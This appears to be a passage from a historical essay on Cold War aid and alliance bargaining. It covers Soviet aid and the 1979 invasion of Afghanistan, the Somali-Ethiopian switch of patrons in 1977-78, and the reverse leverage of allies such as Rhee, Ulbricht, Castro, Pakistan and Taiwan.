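With the border calmer, the superpowers competed less. American and Soviet diplomats in Kabul became friends, and Rakove writes that détente came early to Afghanistan and reduced the kingdom's leverage. Nearly two-thirds of the American aid in the CIA's accounts dates from before 1965, and the special wheat grants ended in 1966. When the Afghan prime minister, Mohammed Hashim Maiwandwal, visited the United States in March 1967, reporters drew him into suggesting a halt to the bombing of Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson then insisted on personally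 approving every Afghan request for aid.

Afghanistan's drawings on Soviet economic aid fell even more steeply, from over $80 million in 1964 to $12 million in 1971 and $11 million in 1972. This was partly because large building projects were finishing and Afghanistan lacked the trained staff to start many new ones. But Moscow also reduced its commitments, from $330 million for the five-year plan that began in 1962 to $119 million for the next. Afghanistan was by then repaying its debts with natural gas from fields that Soviet technicians had found, and the gas it sent in 1970 was worth $14 million. By 1971 it was probably sending the Soviet Union more in gas than it received in new economic aid.

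Arms sales went the other way. Two agreements in 1971 came to $107 million, almost a quarter of everything Afghanistan had ordered since 1956.

### The CIA's judgement in 1973

CIA analysts concluded in January 1973 that Afghanistan had kept its independence "despite the pervasive Soviet presence". The Soviet Union supplied all of Afghanistan's military equipment, half its development funds and about 40 per cent of its trade. Yet Afghanistan had joined no alliance, had never changed its basic policies and was on good terms with the United States and China.

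This was a fair reading of the record, but Moscow had not asked for much. Rakove thinks Soviet leaders wanted a quiet southern border more than they wanted a communist government in Kabul, and a neutral Afghanistan without American bases gave them that. Nobody yet knew what would happen if an Afghan government refused something important to Moscow.

The analysts also reported that more than 2,200 Afghan soldiers had trained in the Soviet Union, compared with about 300 in the United States. They treated this as a detail of the aid programme and drew no political conclusion from it. They thought the Afghan forces could probably do no more than keep order at home, but an army that can control the capital can also overthrow the government.

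### Daoud's return

Six months later part of the army did so. The country was coming out of a severe drought, and American advisers had encouraged the government to tie famine relief to work on rural construction projects. Rakove calls the results disastrous, because the hungriest places often had no workers to spare. In July 1973 Daoud overthrew the king with the help of Soviet-trained officers. MacEachin's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*, a study of the CIA's record, estimates that between a quarter and a third of Afghan army officers had by then trained in the Soviet Union. Daoud also had the support of Parcham, the faction of the Afghan communist party led by Babrak Karmal. The rival faction, Khalq, led by Nur Mohammad Taraki and his deputy, Hafizullah Amin, stayed in opposition.

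Moscow was delighted and in June 1974 promised Daoud $600 million, although he was already removing communists from his cabinet. In spring 1975 he obtained a $2 billion credit from the Shah of Iran, most of it for a railway towards the Persian Gulf that would have made Afghanistan less dependent on both Soviet roads and Pakistani ports. He dismissed forty Soviet-trained officers in October 1975 and began sending others to India and Egypt, whose armies also used Soviet weapons.

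For a time Moscow became more generous. According to NATO (1976), it signed its largest military agreement yet with Afghanistan in 1975. Moscow had also been more generous to Sadat after he expelled his Soviet advisers, but no known Soviet document shows that Daoud's drift away from Moscow led to the 1975 offer.

A former Afghan deputy foreign minister recalled that the United States and its allies also made large-scale aid to Daoud depend on progress with Pakistan. Daoud opened talks with the Pakistani leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in 1976 and pressed the Pashtun issue less. Much of the promised Iranian money never arrived. MacEachin also says Daoud secured agreements worth about $500 million each from Saudi Arabia and the United States, but the American figure looks too high, since it exceeds the total Washington committed between 1950 and 1971.

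In April 1977 Leonid Brezhnev told Daoud in Moscow that the experts from NATO countries working in Afghanistan were spies and had to leave. Daoud called this unacceptable interference, cancelled his remaining private talks and flew home early.

### Why the officers turned on him

The Soviets were already pressing Parcham and Khalq to reunite, and they nominally did so that July. In April 1978 someone murdered a senior Parcham official. The communists blamed the government and held large protests, and Daoud had their leaders arrested. The police left Amin at home long enough for him to send orders to supporters in the army. On 27 April tanks and aircraft attacked the palace, and soldiers killed Daoud that night.

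Soviet aid is not clearly to blame for Daoud's overthrow. Encyclopaedia Iranica's account concludes that the army Daoud created had destroyed him, and *The Nixon Doctrine and U.S. Relations with the Republic of Afghanistan, 1973–1978* argues that his move towards non-alignment eroded relations with Moscow and ended in his overthrow. Moscow certainly knew that the communists were planning a coup. But former Afghan and Soviet officials all described a plan for around August, and the April rising seems to have surprised Soviet leaders, who then made the best of it.

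Soviet training gave Afghanistan's communists a following among officers who commanded tanks and aircraft, but it does not by itself explain the 1978 coup. Egypt's army had thousands of Soviet advisers, and Sadat sent them home without losing power. In Afghanistan, Soviet-trained officers had put Daoud in office in 1973. They turned against him after he dismissed some of their colleagues and outlawed the communist party, and Amin was recruiting among them. Daoud's purges and the rivalry between the two communist factions gave the communists reasons to strike.

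Aid probably weakened the government more gradually. Rakove points out that Kabul never developed an efficient tax system, and that its attempts to raise more money at home made it unpopular.

Rakove argues that Afghanistan was not doomed and that its position between the superpowers was stable until 1978. *Our Men in Kabul*, Nunan's (2025) review of Rakove's book, also stresses chance and individual choices. Terry Anderson, another member of the roundtable, is less persuaded, and thinks Kabul's rapid changes of government made it a poor investment for either side. These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because Afghan foreign policy stayed much the same under successive prime ministers. But the policy depended on a small ruling family, and the 1978 coup killed, jailed or exiled most of the people who knew how to conduct it.

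### The invasion

Taraki and Amin drove Parcham's leaders out of government within months. They tried to impose land reform and new marriage laws by decree, and arrested those who objected, including many clergy. Revolts spread with Pakistani help. In March 1979, part of the garrison in Herat, the main western city, joined an uprising. Soviet leaders discussed sending troops that month but listed many good reasons not to.

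Amin had Taraki killed that autumn. In December Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wrote to Brezhnev that Amin was in secret contact with an American agent and had promised tribal leaders a "policy of neutrality" (Andropov 1979, *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev*). The National Security Archive (2019) concludes from Politburo documents that the real motive for the invasion was fear that Amin would go over to the Americans. The letter is better evidence of that fear than of Amin's intentions.

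For more than twenty years, Moscow had accepted neutrality from Afghan kings and prime ministers. By 1979 it had a communist government there to lose, and Andropov was warning that the Americans might put missiles or listening posts in the country. Other governments had won weapons and wheat by seeming ready to change sides. When Amin gave the same impression, perhaps unintentionally, he brought on an invasion, because Soviet troops were next door and the United States had no practical way to defend him. American officials had told Ludin much the same in 1954.

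The airlift began on Christmas Eve. Soviet forces seized Kabul and killed Amin, and two divisions with about 25,000 men followed on roads that Soviet engineers had built as aid.

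## Somalia and Ethiopia change patrons, 1977–1978

In 1976 the United States armed Ethiopia and the Soviet Union armed Somalia. Two years later Ethiopia had Soviet weapons, while Somalia had broken with Moscow and was still waiting for American support. Egypt and India had each bargained with the superpowers largely on their own, but Somalia and Ethiopia were hostile neighbours competing for the same patrons, and Somalia, the smaller of the two, lost badly.

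### The Ogaden and the two bases

Somalia and Ethiopia quarrelled over the Ogaden, a dry region of eastern Ethiopia where nearly everyone is Somali. Ayoob (1978), in *The Horn of Africa*, traces the dispute to the late nineteenth century, when Emperor Menelik took the region and accepted the European colonies on the Somali coast in return for recognition of his own claim. The British and Italian colonies united as independent Somalia in 1960, and the new state wanted the Ogaden, Djibouti and north-eastern Kenya. Most African governments had inherited equally arbitrary borders and did not want them challenged. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) declared existing borders inviolable, so any patron that backed Somalia's claims risked offending most of the continent.

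Ethiopia's bargaining asset was Kagnew, a communications station near Asmara in Eritrea. Washington leased it in 1953 for 25 years, in a deal that included military aid and American support at the UN for Ethiopia's absorption of Eritrea. According to a State Department record, the military grants were $12 million a year for 1969 and 1970. By then, a senior Pentagon official accepted that the United States would eventually leave Kagnew. In the mid-1970s the United States began moving the station's work to Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, so it had little need to renew the lease, which was due to expire in 1978.

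The Soviet navy wanted to use Berbera, a Somali port on the Gulf of Aden. Most of its ships in the Indian Ocean came from Vladivostok, about three weeks' sailing away, so they spent much of each deployment in transit (Remnek, *Soviet Policy in the Horn of Africa*, a study for the US Army War College, 1980). In 1972 Somalia gave them unrestricted use of Berbera, and Moscow began modernising the Somali army in return. Soviet warships made 20 working visits to Somali ports that year and 71 in 1976, out of 119 in the whole Indian Ocean. The Soviets also ran a communications station and flew reconnaissance aircraft from Somali airfields.

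The Soviet presence was awkward for a nationalist government to justify. In July 1975 the head of the Somali secret police, who was also the president's son-in-law, asked the guards to let a visiting American senator into the communications station, but a Soviet officer inside apparently overruled him.

### Ethiopia changes suppliers

Ethiopian officers overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974 and formed a ruling committee, the Dergue. American arms deliveries rose over the next two years. But the Dergue was nationalising the economy and losing a war in Eritrea, where guerrillas routed a peasant militia of 40,000 men in the summer of 1976. That December the Dergue signed its first arms agreement with the Soviet Union, for roughly $100 million of older equipment such as T-34 tanks. At about the same time, the outgoing Ford administration cancelled military grants to Ethiopia.

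In February 1977 the pro-Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Mengistu Haile Mariam became the Dergue's leader. A few weeks later the new Carter administration suspended military aid on human rights grounds. Mengistu retaliated in April by expelling the American military advisers and closing Kagnew Station, and in May he went to Moscow and signed a deal for about $500 million of more modern weapons. Moscow was keen to replace the United States as Ethiopia's supplier, and Washington did not try very hard to stay because Kagnew was nearly redundant, so there is little sign of a bidding war.

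Moscow hoped to keep Somalia as well. In April, according to Remnek, it followed the Cubans in proposing a federation of Ethiopia, Somalia, South Yemen and soon-to-be-independent Djibouti, in which Eritrea and the Ogaden would have wide autonomy. Somalia's president, Siad Barre, was unenthusiastic. On 17 May he told the Soviet ambassador that he was not ready to sit down with Mengistu, according to a Soviet Foreign Ministry note published by the Wilson Center.

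### What Siad thought Washington had promised

Siad was already looking for another supplier. On 11 May his ambassador in Washington, Addou, told Vice President Walter Mondale in a meeting that only he and Siad knew of the approach. Mondale (1977), in *Memorandum From Vice President Mondale to President Carter*, reported that Addou wanted a formal answer on arms within a month, even if the first deliveries were small. Addou said American arms would definitely lead Somalia to end its military arrangements with Moscow. When Mondale asked about Berbera, Addou said Somalia might also reconsider Soviet use of it.

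This was an unusually explicit offer to change sides. Mondale promised no weapons but, like Secretary of State Cyrus Vance before him, encouraged Somalia to buy them elsewhere. He also said the United States would be supportive.

Two more signals followed. Around June, according to press reports that Remnek cites, a State Department official told Siad's American doctor, Kevin Cahill, that Washington was "not averse to further guerrilla pressure in the Ogaden". In late July Washington announced that it had agreed "in principle" to help meet Somalia's legitimate defence needs. The Somali army invaded the Ogaden on 23 July, the date given in the Heritage Foundation's *War in the Horn of Africa* (1978).

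The Somalis later said that the Americans had encouraged their offensive. Richard Moose, the assistant secretary of state for African affairs, did not deny that there had been assurances, but said they were not such that "a prudent man would have mounted an offensive". Louise Woodroofe, the historian who edited the American documents, writes in the State Department's *Preface* that officials were tempted to arm Somalia for Cold War reasons, although the administration had said it would not treat every African problem as a contest with Moscow.

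American hints probably did not cause the war. Somalia was already well advanced in recruiting and training guerrillas for the Ogaden in 1976, before Carter took office, and the public announcement came after the offensive had begun. Remnek argues that Somalia attacked because it saw an opportunity. Ethiopia was falling apart, and its army was midway through changing from American to Soviet weapons and would be much harder to beat once it had finished. The hints more plausibly affected what Siad expected to happen afterwards. If he thought Washington would replace Moscow as his supplier, fighting a Soviet client with Soviet weapons would have seemed less reckless.

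In September, according to a State Department telegram, Under Secretary of State Philip Habib told a Tunisian diplomat that Washington had agreed in principle to supply Somalia with defensive arms. He added that since the fighting began, Washington had told Somalia it would send none while the conflict lasted.

### From the invasion to the break

The Somalis did well at first, taking the tank base at Jijiga in September after Ethiopian units mutinied. Moscow was slow to help Ethiopia and kept sending Somalia light arms and spare parts for several weeks. It also signed two new economic aid agreements with Somalia after the invasion. But when Siad visited Moscow in late August, Leonid Brezhnev would not see him, and around the same time the Soviets promised Ethiopia another $385 million in weapons.

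Ethiopia was pressing Moscow too. It was trying rather desperately to restore its military ties with the United States, and on 18 September Mengistu publicly said that socialist countries still arming Somalia were complicit with a reactionary regime. By mid-October the Soviet ambassador had announced that deliveries to Somalia had stopped. Remnek thinks the rebuke may have contributed to the halt, but he relied mainly on newspapers and radio broadcasts, so he could not show what Soviet officials said to each other about it.

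On 13 October Addou gave Habib a written proposal under which Somalia would end its 1974 friendship treaty with Moscow, ask the Soviet advisers to leave, sign military, political and economic agreements with the United States and provide port facilities for the US Navy. Vance (1977), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, described Habib's reply about a week later. Habib congratulated Addou on Somalia's help in freeing hostages from a hijacked German airliner and turned the proposal down, "but gently". He said that Somalia's relations with the Soviets were its own affair and that military cooperation was impossible while the fighting continued.

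Addou objected that the Soviets were heavily arming Ethiopia. Within six months, he said, Somalia would have arms from neither superpower, would lose the war and would have to accept Soviet terms. He again asked the United States to let Iran and Saudi Arabia pass on American weapons. Habib deflected the request, and Carter wrote "good" in the margin.

Siad broke with Moscow anyway on 13 November. After a ten-hour meeting of the ruling party's central committee, Somalia cancelled the treaty, expelled the advisers and closed its ports to the Soviet navy. Siad gave up at once everything that Moscow valued, whereas Sadat had left it something to lose in 1972. Also unlike Sadat, Siad had first asked Washington for a deal, and Washington had refused. Saudi Arabia had reportedly put up $300 million for the eviction, which may have helped him decide, and he may have hoped the Americans would change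 their minds once the Soviets had gone.

Until then the Soviets had held back. A few days after the expulsion a Soviet general arrived in Ethiopia to direct the war, and in late November Moscow began a huge airlift and sealift. Cuban combat troops followed in December, eventually numbering about 16,000. Remnek doubts that Ethiopia needed so much help, because its lines had held since September and the Somali offensive had nearly peaked. The scale of the intervention owed more to Siad's challenge, and Moscow knew that no Western government would arm him while he occupied another country's territory.

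The Ethiopians and Cubans attacked in February 1978. In early March, Vance sent Siad a final appeal in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Somalia*. Vance told him that the president would ask Congress for authority to supply some defensive weapons if Siad withdrew, but that otherwise American law would forbid aid even if Ethiopia invaded Somalia. Somali forces left the Ogaden that month, less than five months after Addou's forecast.

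The rivalry between the superpowers was intense throughout, but it did not produce an American offer that Somalia could use. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to link arms control talks to a Soviet withdrawal from the Horn, while Vance argued that an arms agreement mattered more. ISSF's *Roundtable XV 29* discusses a book by Woodroofe that treats the dispute over the Horn as a major reason for the failure of détente.

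### Two sellers, two buyers

A change to the auction model shows how competition between clients can affect what they receive. In the earlier example, Washington would offer up to 100 and Moscow up to 60, and a single country that would have accepted 15 got 60.

If the country has an identical neighbour and each superpower needs only one of the two, perhaps for a port on the same stretch of sea, Washington can offer 15 to one and Moscow 15 to the other. Neither has to go higher, because its rival already has what it wants. The price falls from 60 to 15, although each superpower values a port as much as before. Either country might haggle for more, but without a competing bid to push the price up.

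The smaller country does even worse if the two are enemies and cannot share a patron. Suppose Moscow values Ethiopia at 60 and Somalia at 30, and each would accept aid worth 15. Moscow would gain 60 after aid if it could have both, which is why a federation was attractive. If it must choose, it gains 45 from Ethiopia and only 15 from Somalia. To match Ethiopia, Somalia would have to forgo aid and give Moscow something worth 15. Washington, the other possible patron, offered Somalia nothing as long as the Somali army was in the Ogaden.

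The numbers are invented, but Moscow did have good reasons to value Ethiopia more. Ethiopia had about ten times Somalia's population, the OAU had its headquarters in Addis Ababa, and defending Ethiopia's borders put the Soviet Union on the popular side in Africa. Berbera was the main reason to favor Somalia. It had also become a bargaining chip in 1977, when the superpowers began talks on limiting their navies in the Indian Ocean and Moscow hoped to get the Americans out of Diego Garcia.

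Remnek thinks the Soviets took a calculated risk with Berbera because they overestimated their hold over Siad. Somalia depended on them for weapons, fuel and technicians, and they kept its army short of supplies and spare parts. They reasoned that no Western government would back a Somali war, so Siad would have to accept Ethiopia as their new client. They were right that the West would not back the war, but Siad did not accept the new client, and his army was small enough to fight for some months on the supplies it had.

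The Soviets might have backed Ethiopia even if they had foreseen the break with Somalia. Somalia wanted them to drop Ethiopia, and Remnek suggests that giving in to "blackmail over access" would have set a dangerous precedent for every other port they used. Losing Berbera also hurt them less than one would expect from how often their ships had visited. Even without it, the Soviet navy kept more ships in the Indian Ocean during the sealift than ever before, and it later made do with an island off Eritrea and better access to Aden.

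Ethiopia kept a good deal of freedom. The Soviets wanted a negotiated settlement in Eritrea, but Mengistu used their weapons to keep pursuing a military one.

### Berbera on offer again

After the defeat, Siad tried to offer Washington the military access he had withdrawn from Moscow. He gave the Americans a written assurance in April 1978 that Somalia would not use force against its neighbours, and they scheduled a military survey team for 10 July. They postponed the visit a week before it was due because Somalia was again supporting guerrillas in the Ogaden.

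Dodson (1978) circulated the White House's options in *Agenda and Papers for PRC Meeting July 31, 1978*. The papers mention an earlier, unfulfilled American offer of $10–15 million in equipment. One argument for helping Siad was that he, or more likely a successor, might otherwise go back to the Soviets. But in the accompanying assessment, intelligence analysts called this unlikely and saw no sign that Moscow was interested. Siad therefore could no longer credibly threaten to switch sides. Nor could he frighten Washington with the prospect of his own collapse, as Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia had done, because the analysts doubted that a refusal of American arms would by itself bring him down, and the options paper suggested that a successor might be easier to work with. He could have offered only to abandon the guerrillas, which would have endangered him at home.

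A later *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* proposed selling Somalia two transport aircraft and other non-lethal equipment if the Saudis would pay. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* put the proposal to Carter and added that the Saudis had since decided against it.

Washington became more interested in Somalia after the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it wanted bases near the Persian Gulf. But by then several governments had ports and airfields to offer. In January 1980, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, officials prepared to send one negotiating team to Kenya, Somalia and Oman. The team would offer Somalia $40 million a year in arms credits for two years and try to hold to that figure. It would offer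 Oman $25 million a year. Officials wanted to avoid paying fees for access, because paying one country would set a precedent for the others. They also planned to tell Siad that the United States would not respond to an attack he had provoked.

Siad tried to get more from the Americans in return for signing. In May he told the American ambassador that if he signed, he would lose Iraqi oil and the Soviets would demand repayment of Somalia's debts. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Somalia to the Department of State* lists what he wanted, including air defences, European weapons, Arab money and a visit to the United States. He asked the Americans not to "stick on the $40 million", but he insisted that these were suggestions and not conditions.

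The two governments signed on 22 August 1980. Fourteen months later, the Reuters correspondent Debusmann reported in *Washington's indifference confuses Somali Govt* that Somalia had not received "a single shell, gun, or radar screen". American ships were refuelling up the coast at Djibouti, and an Arab diplomat thought Washington could easily do without Berbera. Somali officials suspected that the Americans were stalling because they hoped to win back Ethiopia, the larger neighbour with which Somalia was still competing.

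| Date | Arms supplier and client | Millions of dollars | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1976 | Soviet Union to Ethiopia | about 100 | Older equipment |
| May 1977 | Soviet Union to Ethiopia | about 500 | More modern weapons, slow to arrive at first |
| August–September 1977 | Soviet Union to Ethiopia | 385 | Deliveries increased soon afterwards |
| By July 1978 | United States to Somalia | 10–15 | Offered but not delivered |
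| August 1980 | United States to Somalia | 45, in credits | Nothing delivered by October 1981 |

After Ethiopian forces crossed into Somalia in 1982, Washington sped up its deliveries and raised its pledge of economic and military aid from $45 million to $80 million. Country Studies says Siad used the new weapons against his opponents at home. By 1991 both he and Mengistu had fallen from power.

Berbera now lies in Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia that year. In February 2026 Somalia offered to renew the 1980 agreement, as Geeska's *Mogadisu revives cold-war pact as Somaliland courts U.S* (2026) reported, while Somaliland was making its own offer to the United States.

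## Leverage of allies that could not change sides

Siad Barre could at least offer to change patrons, even if no other patron wanted him, but many allies of the superpowers could not. President Syngman Rhee of South Korea could hardly join the communist camp, whose armies had tried to conquer his country. Walter Ulbricht, the party leader of East Germany, governed with Soviet troops stationed across his country. Yet both got a lot from their patrons, partly by defying them. A weak ally's influence over its own patron is called reverse leverage. If loyal allies did as well as Nasser or Nehru, the threat to change sides mattered less than non-aligned leaders believed.

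The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known account in a 1971 essay, *The Big Influence of Small Allies*. He wrote that small allies negotiated officially with the American government, won friends in particular agencies (such as an air force that wanted a base) and appealed to American voters and interest groups. According to Spindel's summary of his argument in *Arms for influence?* (2023), they could exploit the American commitment to stop countries falling to communism like dominoes. A government that played the loyal ally could complain and ask for more without endangering the alliance. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's list to bargaining, lobbying and bonding through political and institutional ties.

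In the auction model, a client with no rival bidder should get only its minimum price, which was 15 in the earlier example. To fit allies that could not change sides, the model must also account for the risk of collapse. Suppose Washington values the client's territory at 20 and believes that its fall would do another 50 in damage to other allies' confidence. Washington would then pay up to 70 to prevent a collapse, even without a Soviet bid. The client can get this much only if refusing it aid would really endanger it. *Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship 2018) points to the related puzzle of why patrons keep reassuring their allies when doing so gives up the threat to abandon them.

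Moscow had similar trouble with its allies. After the East German and Soviet archives opened, Harrison (1993) concluded in *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'* that in the Berlin crisis "the tail wagged the dog far more than the West realized". Papers at a Moscow conference in January 1993 suggested that several other Soviet satellites also had more freedom than Western scholars had thought.

### Clients close to collapse

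In November 1961 the Kennedy administration offered President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam many more military advisers for his war against communist guerrillas. In return it wanted reforms and a share in his government's decisions. Diem replied that his country did not want to be a protectorate. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, record that Washington settled for closer consultation within weeks. American officials could not withhold the help without risking the defeat they feared. The number of American military personnel in the country rose from about 3,000 at the end of 1961 to about 16,000 two years later.

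*Economic Logic of the Alliance Curse* calls this a "commitment trap", in which a patron props up a bad government for fear of a worse one. Foreign money lets a ruler neglect taxpayers and voters, which makes the government more fragile and its next appeal for help more convincing. The paper reports that the most corrupt fifth of developing countries received two-thirds of American aid in 1985–89. That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since a few large recipients that Washington was paying for other reasons could produce the same figure.

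Diem's weakness protected him only while Washington thought his fall would make matters worse. By the autumn of 1963, many American officials believed he was losing the war. His brother, Ngo Dinh Nhu, was also hinting at contacts with North Vietnam, the closest the family came to threatening to change sides. Washington suspended some aid and told plotting generals that it would not thwart them, and they overthrew and killed Diem that November. Nhu's hints were only one of several reasons Washington turned against Diem, but they probably hurt him, much as Soviet suspicion that Amin would turn to the Americans later hurt Amin in Kabul.

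Rhee had more success, though he could not get what he most wanted, to keep fighting until Korea was united. *The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers* (1975) ranks five methods his government used on Washington between 1950 and 1953. Moral appeals worked best. Public calls for help and for cooperation against the common enemy also worked, while calculated bargaining proposals and refusals to cooperate achieved the least.

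The most famous refusal came on 18 June 1953, when Rhee released about 27,000 anti-communist prisoners to wreck the armistice talks. After an American envoy spent over two weeks in Seoul, Rhee promised not to obstruct the armistice, and the United States promised a defence treaty, a first $200 million in economic aid and support for a larger South Korean army. Rhee's defiance may have won less than this sequence suggests. President Eisenhower had offered the treaty on 6 June, before the release, and a larger South Korean army suited him because Americans were tired of doing the fighting.

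The ranking may still place defiance slightly too low, since Eisenhower made his offer after Rhee had spent weeks threatening to fight on alone. Washington refused to resume the war, and American commanders had a plan to remove Rhee if he turned on them.

### Ulbricht and the Berlin Wall

East Germany relied on the Soviet Union for its defence and much of its economy. But Khrushchev thought that if communism failed there, the world would blame the Soviet system. East Germans were leaving in large numbers, and by the end of 1958 well over 90 per cent of them were doing so through the open border with West Berlin, the Western-held half of a city deep inside East Germany.

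In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty and a demilitarised West Berlin, or he would give Ulbricht control of the roads and air routes to the city. Harrison finds that Moscow was in charge at this stage. Even an East German diplomatic note that September had followed Soviet instructions almost word for word.

Khrushchev then let his deadlines pass, and the East Germans began to act on their own. In January 1960 they prepared a protest to the Western powers without consulting the Soviets. That September their border guards demanded identification from Walter Dowling, the American ambassador to West Germany, as he entered East Berlin. A worried Soviet diplomat twice asked what else they were planning, and East Germany's ambassador to Moscow said he did not know. Such acts did Ulbricht little harm, but each risked a quarrel with Washington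 that Khrushchev would have to settle.

The two leaders met in Moscow on 30 November 1960. Khrushchev asked Ulbricht to leave the border alone until he had dealt with the new president, Kennedy. He added that if talks failed, they would have to sign a separate peace treaty in 1961. Ulbricht, who had wanted this for two years, said "nyet", because a West German boycott would ruin his economy. He agreed only after Khrushchev promised to supply whatever East Germany needed. (Khrushchev did refuse him 68 tons of gold.)

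In January an East German delegation arrived in Moscow unannounced on its way to Beijing, which was by then openly quarrelling with the Soviets. The East Germans may have meant the trip as a hint, but China could not have taken Moscow's place. China was in the middle of a famine, and diplomatic reports suggest that it feared a treaty would start a war.

According to a Czech defector, Ulbricht asked to close the border at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March, and his allies refused. On 15 June he told Western reporters that nobody intended to build a wall, though the question had not mentioned one. About 20,000 people left East Germany in June and 30,000 in July. Harrison thinks Ulbricht probably made the remark to cause a panic that would force Khrushchev to act, but acknowledges that no document settles the question. A Soviet diplomat who worked with Ulbricht believed he was only repeating a phrase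 of Khrushchev's.

On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border with West Berlin. In a letter a month later, quoted in the Wilson Center's *East Germans Pressured Soviets to Build the Berlin Wall*, Ulbricht told Khrushchev that a socialist country could not compete peacefully with West Germany across open borders. But Ulbricht never got the separate peace treaty or control of the access routes to West Berlin, and in late September Khrushchev warned him against new measures at the border. Harrison describes the Wall as partly an attempt to contain Ulbricht in *Senior CWIHP Scholar Hope Harrison Publishes Op-Ed in German weekly*.

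Harrison presents strong evidence that Ulbricht acted without permission and that this alarmed Soviet officials, but weaker evidence that he changed the outcome. The records of the top Soviet leadership were still closed in 1993, and Khrushchev might have agreed to the Wall without pressure from Ulbricht, because East Germany was losing 30,000 people a month. The Wall was also the least risky of Ulbricht's requests.

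### Cuba acts first

In August 1975 Fidel Castro asked Brezhnev to support a Cuban military operation in Angola, where three movements were fighting for control as Portugal left. Brezhnev refused. South African troops invaded that October, and on 4 November Castro decided to send combat troops anyway, using ageing Cuban airliners and ships. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in closed Cuban archives, found that Castro did not consult Moscow first. In January 1976 the Soviets began flying Cuban soldiers to Angola, and by the spring about 36,000 were there. Henry Kissinger, who had assumed that Castro was following Soviet orders, accepted in his memoirs that he had been wrong.

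Castro risked less than it appears when he sent troops to Angola, because Moscow was already arming the MPLA. He was asking Moscow to take a larger risk for something it wanted. Siad Barre also acted before securing Soviet support when he invaded the Ogaden, but his patron wanted Ethiopia to win.

### Bases and supply routes

Portugal was a founding member of NATO and a right-wing dictatorship, so it could not credibly threaten to join the Soviet bloc, but it could threaten to evict the Americans from their air base in the Azores. In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the UN over its rule in Angola. When the base agreement expired at the end of 1962, the Portuguese dictator, António Salazar, let the Americans stay without renewing it, so he could ask them to leave at any time. American criticism of Portuguese colonialism became much milder, and officials openly discussed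 the base as a reason. Komer had retaliation of this kind, such as eviction from the base, in mind when he argued that it would be easier to offend the Dutch.

The threat failed when Washington was in a hurry. During the October 1973 war, Nixon needed the Azores to fly arms to Israel, and Salazar's successor, Marcelo Caetano, asked for weapons in return. Nixon replied with a letter so harsh that Caetano allowed the flights without getting the weapons.

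Pakistan gained leverage over the United States after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, because American weapons for the Afghan resistance had to pass through it. In January 1980 President Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to $3.2 billion over six years and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters, and obtained a waiver of the law that had stopped aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Zia did not need to threaten to join Moscow, because he could put pressure on Washington just by being slow to help. Reagan still declined to promise to defend Pakistan against India.

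### Friends in Washington

The United States needed no base or route that Taiwan could offer, and after Nixon's opening to China in 1971 Taiwan was an obstacle. Spindel argues that Taiwan still obtained arms through "loyalty coercion", by reminding Washington of its faithful service and warning that other allies were watching. In December 1972, after a year and a half of requests, the United States let Taiwan build F-5E fighters. Annual American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980. Kissinger said the United States did not need Taiwan, but a sudden reversal would affect other countries.

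Spindel contrasts this with Pakistan in the 1960s, which had a real alternative in China and did worse. President Ayub Khan repeatedly threatened to turn to Beijing, but Washington did not offer a long-term military aid package and cut off arms after the 1965 war with India. The comparison contradicts the idea that being able to change sides gives an ally leverage, though it somewhat understates what Pakistan received. Pakistan did get F-104 fighters in 1961, after asking seven times and while hosting an American intelligence base.

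The Taiwanese evidence also has a problem. Spindel quotes a "Vice Premier Teng" as a Taiwanese leader who told Kissinger in October 1975 that Europeans were starting to doubt American promises. Teng was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping of China, whom Kissinger was visiting in Beijing that month. Kissinger's worry about other allies is well documented, but Taiwan's role in causing it is less so.

Taiwan's supporters in Congress may have mattered as much as its loyalty. In 1979 Congress rewrote President Carter's bill on relations with the island to promise defensive weapons, and passed it by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate. But Taiwan could not stop Carter from recognising Beijing, ending the defence treaty and withholding new arms sales that year.

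Israel had even stronger supporters in the United States. In the 1960s, Spindel writes, it tried to present itself as a core American ally, but the European allies did not take Washington's treatment of it as a sign of how they would be treated. It had more success with American politicians, and when President Ford held up new arms agreements in 1975 to make Israel more flexible over the Sinai, 76 senators signed a letter supporting it. That September Israel agreed to a further withdrawal in return for more than $2 billion in aid and a promise that Washington would not negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization until that group accepted Israel's right to exist. Presidents could still prevail over Israel's supporters in Congress. Eisenhower made Israel leave the Sinai in 1957 despite opposition from Senate leaders, and in 1981 Reagan got the sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia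 through the Senate by 52 votes to 48.

Lawfare's *America's Ally Problem* observes that the American system gives foreigners many points of access. Moscow had no Congress to lobby, but Ulbricht had a sympathetic Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Pervukhin. Harrison suspects that some proposals Pervukhin sent to Moscow in July 1961 came from the East Germans.

### When patrons insisted

Patrons often did impose their will on these allies. Khrushchev did not consult Castro before agreeing to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Early in 1968, when Castro was criticising Soviet policy in Latin America, Moscow held back the extra oil he needed. That August he endorsed the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. In 1976 the United States made South Korea give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, and soon afterwards it forced Taiwan to stop similar work.

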